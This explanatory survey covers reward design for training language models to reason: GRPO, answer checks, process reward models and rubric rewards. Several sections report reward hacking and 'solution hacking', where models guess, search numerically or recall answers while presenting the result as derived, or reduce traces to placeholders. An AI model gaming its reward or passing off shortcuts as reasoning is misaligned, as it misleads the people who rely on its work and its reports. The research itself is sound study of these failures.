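# Verifiable rewards, rubric rewards and general process criteria for training language models to reason

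## How reinforcement learning rewards a model's reasoning

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model to predict text and later train it with reinforcement learning. In this later stage, the model attempts problems, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts similar to those that scored well more likely. Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming came from this stage.

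The score is called the reward, and the trainer has to decide what it depends on. The simplest choice is the final answer. The reward can also depend on the reasoning that led to the answer, but then the trainer needs a way to tell good reasoning from bad. One way is to write a checklist for each problem. Another is to apply the same few standards to every problem, which would take far less work, but whether this works well enough is an open question. Most design choices in this field relate to that question.

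### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each complete response sampled from it a rollout. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, divides a training step into six stages. The trainer draws a batch of problems. The policy generates several rollouts for each problem, and the system records the probability of each token as it is generated. A reward function assigns each rollout a number. The algorithm then compares the numbers within each problem's group and gives every rollout an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the other rollouts in its group. It uses the advantages to compute a loss, and the loss to make a small change to the model's weights. The updated policy then generates the next batch of rollouts.

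Sampling is random, so rollouts on the same problem differ, and the method depends on those differences. It reinforces what the policy already gets right some of the time, so if the policy never solves a problem, there is no success to reinforce. A cap on how far any token's probability can move in one step, typically about 20%, keeps a single batch from badly damaging the model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the first reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained one of them, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. The reward depended only on the correctness of the answer and the format of the response. Over the run, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

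### From rewards to advantages

R1-Zero's algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to estimate how well the policy should expect to do. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. For rollout i, with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

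Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy writes four rollouts with rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The update makes the two correct rollouts more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the one correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so the update reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

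Now suppose all four rollouts are correct. The mean is 1, every difference from it is 0, and so is every advantage. The standard deviation is also 0, so programmers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The same thing happens when all four are wrong, and in both cases the policy learns nothing from the problem.

The rollouts in a group often all succeed or all fail. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, point out that if the policy solves a problem with probability p, this happens in a group of G rollouts with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Across the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, they put the share of such groups at 44%. Verma describes a run on a task too hard for the model, in which the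 reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

Later variants of GRPO change this part of the formula. *DAPO* (2025) discards groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduces Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by the standard deviation because it gives questions different weights depending on their difficulty.

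Another remedy is to let the reward take values between 0 and 1, so that two wrong attempts can receive different scores and attempts within the group can be compared again. Scoring the reasoning does this, and it can also separate rollouts that all reached the right answer. Verma warns that a reward with a range of values offers more ways to raise the score without solving more problems.

### One number for the whole response

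GRPO computes one advantage per rollout and copies it to every token. In a rollout with advantage +1, the decisive insight, the false start before it and the word "therefore" all get +1. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter responses. The survey gives response lengths of about 500 tokens for grade-school problems, but 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. The difficulty of identifying which step mattered is called credit assignment. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, which is too little to identify that step among thousands of tokens.

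Bay and Yearick's algebra helps explain why right-or-wrong rewards work even though many individual tokens get credit they did not earn. The update on a problem points from the average of the incorrect rollouts toward the average of the correct ones, and its strength is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Habits equally common in both sets of rollouts therefore roughly cancel out, while habits more common in the correct ones are reinforced. But many correct steps are penalized because they appear in responses with wrong answers. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample in which half of the steps in wrong-answer responses were correct.

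PPO is the main common method that gives each token its own advantage, which it computes using an extra network, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). *DeepSeekMath* also included a version of GRPO with a reward at the end of each reasoning step, which requires a way to score individual steps. It normalizes those rewards across all the steps in the group, then gives each token the sum of the rewards for its own step and all later ones. A mistake in step five therefore counts against steps one to five but not step six.

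### Four ways to score the same answer

A small problem shows the options. A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 19 of them. How many rolls are left? The answer is 29. Suppose the policy writes three rollouts, A, B and C, with the working shown at the top of each column.

| Reward | A: 6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 19 = 29 | B: 6 × 8 = 46, 46 − 19 = 29 | C: 6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 19 = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
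| Check of the final answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of correct steps | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rubric for this problem | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| General criteria | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. Here the reward is also verifiable, meaning that a mechanical check can determine it, because a program can compare the last number with 29. Both calculations in rollout B are wrong, but it passes the check because the errors cancel. For code, the check is usually a set of tests. Training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

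A process reward depends on the reasoning that led to the result. A simple example, in the table's second row, is the fraction of steps that are correct. Errors such as 6 × 8 = 46 can be identified by people or by a model trained on people's labels. A common choice now is a judge, which is a language model that receives the problem, the response and some instructions, and returns a score. Trainers often also give the judge a reference answer, which is a trusted answer or solution to compare against.

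The instructions may include a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. An instance-specific rubric is written for a single problem. For the baker problem, it might have three criteria: the response finds that there were 48 rolls (weight 2), subtracts the rolls sold from the rolls made (weight 1), and gives 29 as the answer (weight 2). The reward is the weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the total weight. B misses only the 48 and C misses only the 29, so both get 3/5. They tie because those two criteria have equal weight, and a rubric that gave finding the 48 more weight than the final answer would rank C higher. In the Rubrics as Rewards method, a language model writes such criteria for every prompt.

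General criteria are one fixed set for every problem in a domain, or for all problems. The last row uses two, equally weighted: every calculation is correct, and the plan leads to the answer given correct arithmetic. Neither was written specifically for the bakery problem. However, the problem's own rubric gives the judge the number 48, while the general criteria leave the judge to find the mistake unaided. Finding it is trivial in a problem about rolls and trays, but may be most of the work of grading a research-level proof.

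Rubrics and process rewards overlap but are not the same. Chen and colleagues distinguish rubrics for the output from rubrics for the process, and a rubric can consist entirely of criteria for the final response. Wolfe observes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that an ordinary answer check is a rubric with a single criterion. A judge can also give a pure outcome reward by deciding whether two differently phrased answers agree.

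The choice of reward changes what the policy learns. From the rewards in the first row, the GRPO formula gives A and B an advantage of +0.71 each and C −1.41. From the second row, it gives A +1.22, C 0 and B −1.22. Training on the answer check therefore makes B's faulty arithmetic more likely, while training on the steps makes it less likely.

### Hidden reasoning and the written solution

Many reasoning models produce reasoning first and then a response. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a prompt template that has the model put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The text before the response, which is not meant as output, is the hidden reasoning, or private chain of thought. Any reasoning in the response itself, such as a derivation or a proof, is the written solution. The term "reasoning trace" covers either.

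Experiments differ in whether they grade the chain of thought or the response, and one project can grade both. When DeepSeek trained R1, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the reward model for harmlessness scored the reasoning and the summary together. A third reward measured the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language, because the model tended to mix English and Chinese. This is a process reward that applies the same readability rule to every problem, and DeepSeek accepted a slight loss of performance to use it. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, turned off the models' hidden reasoning and graded the numbered steps in their responses.

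A result about finished proofs may not hold for hidden reasoning, and vice versa. An error in a finished proof is a defect, but an error in hidden reasoning that the model catches three lines later may be harmless or even a useful part of the search, and a judge that deducts points for it could discourage exploration. A reward computed only from the written solution still reinforces the hidden reasoning that came before it, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage.

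### When people labelled the steps

Process rewards are older than GRPO. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) presented the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task, using grade-school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each sampled solution. Steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. The team used these labels to train a process reward model, which predicts whether the steps so far are correct.

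The kind of feedback had little effect on final answers but a larger effect on the reasoning. Without reward models, training on answers alone produced wrong answers 23.5% of the time, compared with 22.3% for imitating human solutions. Among solutions with correct answers, 12.4% of those from the best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers contained at least one wrong step, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. These estimates are noisy. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if an error counts only when both raters flagged it, and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough. Surprisingly, reward models trained only on final-answer labels agreed better with the human step labels than with the answer labels, though the team warned that this might be peculiar to the dataset.

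Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI worked at a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collecting about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a much harder dataset. Their process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the estimates to score a solution. They sampled many solutions per problem and kept the top-scoring one, which was right on 78.2% of the test problems. This clearly beat selecting solutions with a reward model trained on outcomes, and the gap widened as the number of samples grew. On recent science and mathematics exams, the process model scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model.

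This result is limited evidence about reinforcement learning, because Lightman and colleagues never used it to train the model that writes the solutions. They showed that training a reward model on step labels makes it better at selecting among finished solutions. Serving as a reward is a harder test, because a policy in training drifts toward whatever the reward model overrates.

The labels were also expensive. Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate them and could not afford to repeat their data collection for controlled comparisons, so they used their large reward model to label data for smaller ones. Researchers soon looked for substitutes for human labels. Math-Shepherd, one of several that *LeanPRM* (2026) lists, estimates the quality of a step by sampling continuations from it and checking their final answers.

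DeepSeek tried process rewards in *DeepSeekMath*, but for R1-Zero it went back to checking answers and stopped using neural reward models for reasoning, whether they scored outcomes or steps. It had found these models prone to reward hacking in large runs, meaning that the policy raises its score without doing what the designers wanted, and retraining them took a lot of computing power.

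## What a check of the final answer rewards and what it misses

Many research groups followed DeepSeek in rewarding reasoning models only for results that a program can check. Such checks take little compute and are hard to exploit, but a check of only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and a flawed one that happens to reach the right answer. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because they measure the quality of reasoning in different ways.

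### What a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the two usual checks. In mathematics, the model is told to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and a program compares it with the known answer. In competitive programming, a compiler runs the model's code on a set of test cases. R1-Zero also earned an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags, whatever that reasoning contained.

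These checks take far less computing power than generating the rollouts, and the trainer needs only problems with answers or tests. Persuasive writing also can't raise the score, whereas a judge may give a high score to a wrong solution that sounds confident.

Many tasks have no final answer that a program can check. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RLVR as limited to verifiable tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. Even in mathematics, a problem that asks for a proof usually states the conclusion, so a program that checked only the last line would pass almost every attempt. A program can check the proof itself only if the proof is written in a formal language.

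A judge that compares answers with a reference makes it possible to check somewhat more kinds of tasks. DeepSeek found that this method resisted reward hacking and worked well for answers of a phrase or a sentence, but generalized poorly to long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective. Slow checks can also limit training. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because the tests took so long.

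For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and kept reinforcement learning short. R1's last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used rewards from models of human preferences only in the final 400, because longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking.

### The case for rewarding only the answer

Besides reward hacking, DeepSeek had two objections to process reward models: general reasoning does not divide neatly into steps, and it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels do not scale. Better judges may reduce both problems, but reward hacking is a risk with any learned scorer, including a judge with a rubric. DeepSeek based its objections on its own failed attempts and added that those failures did not prove the approach unworkable.

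DeepSeek also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, partly because the solutions people write down often leave out the reflection and checking that produced them. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no instruction in how to reason, but during training its responses grew longer and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

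These changes suggest that answer rewards can produce useful habits of reasoning, but they do not show that the reasoning is correct. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that RLVR does make reasoning more correct. They start from a puzzling result on Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem gets the right answer. Models trained with RLVR do better than their base models on a single attempt, but with many attempts the base model often catches up and then overtakes the trained one. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR only makes a model quicker to find reasoning it could already produce, and narrows its range.

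Wen and colleagues reply that a base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They used it to compare a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the DAPO recipe to its base model. A smaller reasoning model judged the chains of thought, and they checked some of its judgments by hand. The trained model did better at every K they tested, up to 1,024. When they repeated the training themselves, the improvement appeared early and carried over to new questions.

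They also offer a proof. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for unsound reasoning. With a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so the update makes sound reasoning more likely even though nothing in the reward looks at it. Suppose that 30% of the rollouts are sound, that sound ones are right 90% of the time, and that unsound ones are right 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.41, and the advantages average about +1.00 for sound reasoning and −0.43 for unsound reasoning.

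The algebra is simple, and the proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that α exceeds β. Wen and colleagues justify this assumption by citing the logical habits that models acquire in pretraining. Whether α exceeds β, and by how much, must be tested empirically and may vary by task. The proof also treats all unsound reasoning as one class, although some kinds may reach the right answer far more often than others.

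### Wrong steps with right answers

A diagnostic by Xie and colleagues gives rough numbers. They sampled about 1,000 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with its hidden reasoning turned off. A judge that had the reference answer then marked each step as correct or incorrect. The published counts cover 997 solutions.

| | Every step correct | At least one wrong step |
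|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 194 | 194 |
| Wrong answer | 18 | 591 |

Half of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. Uesato and colleagues found a much lower share, 12.4%, for their answer-trained model, though they used grade-school problems and human markers. Of the 1,928 steps in right-answer solutions, 350 (18.2%) were wrong, and a reward for the answer alone would reinforce them. In wrong-answer solutions, 1,622 of the 3,252 steps (49.9%) were correct.

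The 49.9% figure probably overstates the unfairness of penalizing whole solutions. The judge had instructions to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a step that follows properly from an earlier mistake could count as correct. Penalizing such a step does less harm than penalizing a real insight.

Xie and colleagues use these counts to argue against answer-only rewards, but the counts also support the assumption that Wen and colleagues make. Solutions with no wrong step reached the right answer 92% of the time (194 of 212), compared with 25% for the rest (194 of 785). Wrong steps made up 50.1% of the steps in penalized solutions and a much smaller share in rewarded ones. On balance, the answer check favours correct steps, although it misdirects a lot of credit. But the counts pool easy and hard problems, while GRPO compares rollouts on the same problem. Easy problems tend to produce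 both clean steps and right answers, so the gap within a single problem is probably smaller.

### When the answer does not depend on the reasoning

A correct chain of thought may have had little effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* with two measures, neither of which checks whether the reasoning is correct.

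The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), measures how much the model's answer depends on the trace. For a trace of T tokens, the researchers cut it off after the first k tokens, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability pₖ that it gives its original answer. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full trace, and average over all the cuts:

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

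JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. If the model would already answer 29 to the baker problem with near certainty before writing anything, cutting its trace short has almost no effect on its answer, and the CIR is close to 0.

The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), shows whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears, then ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the trace to an answer, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The trace "6 × 8 = 48, then 48 − 19" would pass because it includes all the numbers. "Multiply the trays by the rolls and subtract the ones sold" would probably fail because a reader needs the question to find the numbers.

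Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on each of 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and exercises. Each run used 20,000 examples and rewarded only the answer. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17, and CIR ended below 0.1 on 18. On a matrix-rearranging task, accuracy could rise while the traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate results. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, one model's whole trace became "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its prompt.

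To test whether the reasoning helped, the researchers trained the same model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, training it to answer immediately worked about as well or slightly better, by about five percentage points on average. On the other tasks, training with reasoning did better by 18 points. CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points.

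This fits Wen and colleagues' formula. If the model is equally likely to answer correctly whether its reasoning is sound or not, α equals β, and the average advantage of sound reasoning is zero. The reward then doesn't preserve sound reasoning, so the trace can get worse during training.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to train the model on examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and had the model imitate traces written by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, leaving the final answers out of the training target. Without this step, CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1. With 64 example traces, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of traces.

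The second remedy added a rollout's CIR or SR to its reward for the answer. Rewarding either one generally raised both, while final accuracy stayed about the same. The policy could have raised its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also computed a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question, and that rose too. These rewards need no rubric, because the same calculation works for every problem. But they do not supply knowledge the model lacks, and they did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where accuracy started near zero. SR also requires calls to a second model for every rollout, and the cost kept the team from repeating those runs with different random seeds.

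The decline did not occur when Yu and colleagues ran the same training on the hardest level of the MATH dataset. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. They suggest that RLVR improves the reasoning when a model cannot learn the task without it.

The paper's example from this run shows what the two measures leave out. The problem is to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. That region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trained model's trace instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), then computes ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. The trace is detailed, and a reader can follow it to the right answer, but the shape is wrong. The trace would pass an answer check, and its CIR and SR could both be high. Catching the error requires checking that the reasoning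 is correct as well as the answer, which is the aim of process-consistency training in PRIME.

### Shortcuts that work

Some solutions reach the right answer and contain no false statements, yet skip the reasoning that the problem was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this solution hacking in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They define it as a correct answer for which the model replaced the targeted reasoning at an essential step with a shortcut that experts would not accept and that does not establish the answer. Examples include guessing a formula, searching numerically for a value that fits, and recalling a likely answer and checking it against one fact. The category overlaps with the unjustified leaps that other researchers call Miracle Steps.

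In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model had to find the six consecutive primes that multiply to a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem called for a number-theoretic derivation. This is debatable, since the model found the primes by a sensible method and proved its answer by multiplying them. Their other cases are clearer. In one, a model asked to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope got stuck, recalled that the curve is a parabola, and then added a two-line justification.

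To measure how common this is, they collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Three models voted on whether each solution was a hack, and no model voted on its own work. The rate of hacks was 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 2.2% on a separate set of easy textbook problems. Among answers marked correct, the share of hacks ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

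The individual rates are less certain than the trend. On 300 solutions labelled by specialists, the panel agreed with the labels 75.4% of the time, missing 39% of the hacks and flagging 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds, but with these error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks, and the measured rate would be too high. Models on the panel could not judge their own solutions, which also affects the comparison between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was on the panel, so its solutions were flagged only if both other members voted to flag them, whereas solutions by models outside the panel needed two votes out of three.

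Another experiment supports the view that shortcuts inflate scores. Ren and colleagues gave three of the models stricter instructions that banned shortcuts and let them say they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version, the hack rate fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and derived without shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. That share should have risen if the models could have derived the answers they had been guessing.

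Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR encourages this behaviour, since guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up. They make no causal claim, and their experiments compared finished models rather than following one through training. Hack rates fell across successive versions of GPT and Gemini Pro. In Claude Opus they fell up to version 4.7, then rose from 20.4% to 35.2% in version 4.8. New versions differ in many ways besides the amount of reinforcement learning, so these trends do not show whether RLVR encourages the behaviour.

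The conjecture is compatible with the proof by Wen and colleagues, because that proof concerns only the average over all unsound reasoning. In the example above, 70% of the rollouts were unsound, and 20% of those were right. If one in seven of the unsound rollouts uses a shortcut that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the others are right 10% of the time, unsound reasoning is still right 20% of the time on average, and its average advantage is still −0.43. But the shortcut's advantage is +0.79, so training reinforces it almost as strongly as sound reasoning.

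Training reinforces a shortcut whenever it succeeds more often than the group's average. Once the policy solves more than 80% of its rollouts on this problem, the shortcut in the example falls below average and training starts to discourage it. When the policy can rarely solve a problem properly, even an unreliable guess can be above average. Shortcuts should therefore be most common on the hardest problems, as Ren and colleagues found, although a model without such training might also guess more when it can't solve a problem.

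Grading individual steps would not solve this. Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on 226 solutions with correct answers. It found no error in 14.7% of the hacked solutions and flagged at least one step in 53.0% of the clean ones. A checker like this can pass a numerical search because it contains no mistakes, and may flag an honest derivation for a harmless slip. A judge meant to penalize shortcuts therefore needs some idea of what the problem was testing. A rubric for that problem can provide this, but with general criteria the judge would have to work it out.

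### Which findings conflict

The clearest conflict is between Wen and colleagues, who found that answer rewards improved reasoning, and Yu and colleagues, who found that on many tasks these rewards made the reasoning less important to the answer and harder to follow. They disagree partly because they measured different things. Wen and colleagues used CoT-Pass@K, which checks whether the reasoning is correct, but correct reasoning can have no effect on the answer, just as the false triangle can lead to a right answer.

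Differences in tasks and models probably explain more. Wen and colleagues studied a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics, while most of Yu and colleagues' results come from a 3-billion-parameter model on puzzles. That model could learn some of the puzzles without reasoning. On hard mathematics, Yu and colleagues' measures rose too. Model size may also matter, since their 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, whereas SR generally improved in their 7-billion-parameter model. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that answer rewards tend to improve reasoning when the model needs it to get the answer, which is narrower than the proof suggests.

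Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school word problems. They rated a reasoning trace as valid if it had no contradictions or unsupported jumps, which is close to what Wen and colleagues measured. On 45 test questions, the share of valid traces fell from 56% before training to 40% after training that rewarded only final answers. This is weak evidence against Wen and colleagues, because the difference is about seven questions and the model was far smaller than theirs.

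Rewarding intermediate steps can also produce invalid reasoning. In the same experiment, Palandye and colleagues trained another copy of the model, rewarding it only for the share of its steps that matched calculations in a reference solution. It solved 63.7% of the full test set, compared with 53.8% for the copy trained on answers, but only 22% of its traces were valid. Its solutions were much longer than the reference solutions and often contradicted themselves.

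## How a rubric written for one problem becomes a reward

Palandye and colleagues rewarded only matching calculations, but a rubric written for the problem can also reward the explanation connecting them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI turned such rubrics into a general training method and applied it to questions in medicine and science, many of which have no answer that a program could check. Another group then used rubrics in mathematics, where programs can already check the answers, to discourage models from reaching those answers through bad reasoning.

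### From a question to a score

The method starts with a question and a reference answer. One question in the medical dataset describes a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the excess acid, here 40) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). It then recommends only about 150 mEq in that time, because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky.

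A language model, either o3-mini or GPT-4o, reads the question and the reference answer and writes the rubric. Its instructions ask for 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could check without further information. Each gets one of four labels: essential, important, optional, or pitfall, which means a common mistake. The medical dataset has 20,166 questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. In shortened form, the rubric for the bicarbonate question is:

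| Criterion | Label | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose corrects only part of the deficit | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows that the formula gives 780 mEq before lowering the dose for safety | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
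| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids giving the full amount without mentioning the risks | Pitfall | 0.8 |

The judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion. If cⱼ is 1 when the response meets criterion j and 0 when it does not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. The weights of the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.2. A response that meets every criterion except the recommended dose and the optional remark therefore scores 3.9/5.2, or 0.75.

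If the only criterion is that the final answer matches the reference, r is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the formula reduces to an answer check. In practice, RLVR and rubric training differ in how they check a criterion, and a program that compares two numbers makes fewer mistakes than a judge reading a paragraph of medical advice.

Pitfalls are easy to score backwards. In the formula, a response earns a pitfall's weight by avoiding the mistake. But the original text of the bicarbonate pitfall describes the mistake ("Does not mention the risks…"), so a judge that took it literally would reward the mistake. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, instead subtracts points for a mistake and gives none for avoiding it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescored HealthBench responses with the pitfalls turned into positive criteria, and every score went up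 because models avoid most of the mistakes anyway.

In implicit aggregation, the judge weighs the criteria itself. It receives the question, the response and the whole rubric, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the trainer rescales to between 0 and 1. With 16 rollouts per question and an average of 7.5 criteria, this takes 16 ratings per question, while explicit aggregation takes about 120 verdicts. The judge can also give a response a very low rating for omitting a dose, even if it meets every other criterion, which a fixed weight cannot do, but nobody can see why it gave a 6 rather than a 7.

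### What the update reinforces

GRPO then uses these rewards like any others. Suppose the policy writes four responses to the bicarbonate question, and a separate answer check tests only whether the dose is about 150 mEq.

| Response | Answer check | Advantage | Rubric reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every criterion | 1 | +1.00 | 1.00 | +1.39 |
| Explains the method well but never gives a first dose | 0 | −1.00 | 0.75 | +0.51 |
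| Gives the right dose with no explanation | 1 | +1.00 | 0.35 | −0.92 |
| Calculates 780 mEq and recommends all of it | 0 | −1.00 | 0.33 | −0.98 |

The second response scores 3.9/5.2. The third gets credit for the dose and for avoiding the pitfall, and the fourth for the formula and the patient's data. Training on the rubric makes the second response more likely, even though it does not answer the question, and makes the bare correct answer less likely.

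A clinician might reasonably prefer an explained method to an unexplained number. The last two rows are harder to defend, because a correct dose and a dangerous one get nearly the same reward. Under the rubric writer's instructions, a response without an essential element is invalid, but the weights don't enforce this. An essential criterion is worth only 1.4 times as much as an important one, and exactly as much as an important one plus an optional one.

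Dividing by the total weight puts all questions on the same scale, but it has almost no effect on a standard GRPO update. The total is the same for every rollout on a question, so it cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If every rollout avoids a pitfall, the 0.8 each one earns for it also cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so only criteria that some rollouts meet and others miss affect the advantages.

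Several later methods build on this. *RAR^2* (2026) keeps the criteria that separate the rollouts in a group and on which the judge's verdicts are stable. It improved on Rubrics as Rewards by an average of 3.1% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.7% for a 30-billion-parameter one. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Scale AI, keeps the human weights for evaluation but puts more emphasis in training on criteria that the current policy can learn from. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues) uses rubrics to guide the policy's attempts as well as to score them.

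### What partial credit gains

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) argues for partial credit. An answer check has two possible rewards, whereas the bicarbonate rubric has 34, so imperfect attempts in a group are less likely to all receive the same reward with the rubric.

They also argue that some of the judge's errors average out. If the errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the error in the reward is the variance for one criterion divided by

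(Σ wⱼ)² / Σ wⱼ²

For the bicarbonate rubric this is 5.2²/4.2, or about 6.4. Bhattarai and colleagues point out that the judge's systematic errors do not average out. Adding criteria also dilutes each one. A missing dose changes the reward by 1.0/5.2, or 0.19, while the typical error shrinks only to 0.39 of its size for a single criterion. The noise is therefore about twice as large relative to the signal as it would be with a judge that looked only at the dose. This makes averaging more useful for ranking responses that differ on many criteria than for catching a response that fails the most important criterion.

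The test of this approach trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 100,000 questions with rubrics, which a language model wrote from scientific and technical documents. Only the judge was given the source passage, not the model being trained. On held-out questions, the trained model's share of rubric points rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for a copy trained to imitate answers. Its accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, but by less than a percentage point on grade-school mathematics.

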